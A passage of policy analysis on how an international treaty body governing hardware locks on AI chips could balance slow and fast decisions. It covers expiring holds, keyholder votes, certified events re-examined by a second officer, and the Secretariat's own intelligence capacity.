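Slow procedures have advantages. If every major state must sign a new rule, a temporary majority cannot write one to suit itself. Delay also leaves time to find mistakes, such as the Security Council blaming the wrong group for the Madrid bombings. A keyholder from a small country, without spy satellites or a large technical staff, may be unable to check a great power's accusation in five hours and may feel obliged to accept it.

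But delay favours whoever prefers the default. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that if licences lapse unless keyholders renew them, a state that had secretly defeated its own locks could shut down everyone else's chips by refusing to sign their renewals.

The better protection is to make fast decisions expire quickly. One official can impose a hold within three hours, but it lapses nine hours later. Five keyholders can confirm it, but only for a week at a time. Under both draft treaties, the Director-General's urgent changes likewise lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them. Changing lasting rules, such as the list of events that reverse the default or the number of signatures on a licence, should take months and require nearly all the keyholders to agree.

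Certified events are an exception, because they allow a stop to continue indefinitely without a vote. Someone who faked such an event would gain much more than someone who could only obtain a hold. The legal officer's certificate should therefore expire after 30 days unless a different officer, from a country with no interest in the case, re-examines the evidence and signs a new one. If the second officer disagreed, the cluster would restart unless five keyholders voted to keep it off.

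The small country's problem is harder to solve with rules. The Secretariat could have its own analysts and buy its own satellite images, so the keyholders would not have to rely on one government's account. It could also record how often each government's warnings had proved right. That record would take years to become useful, and a government with a good record could still lie when it mattered most.
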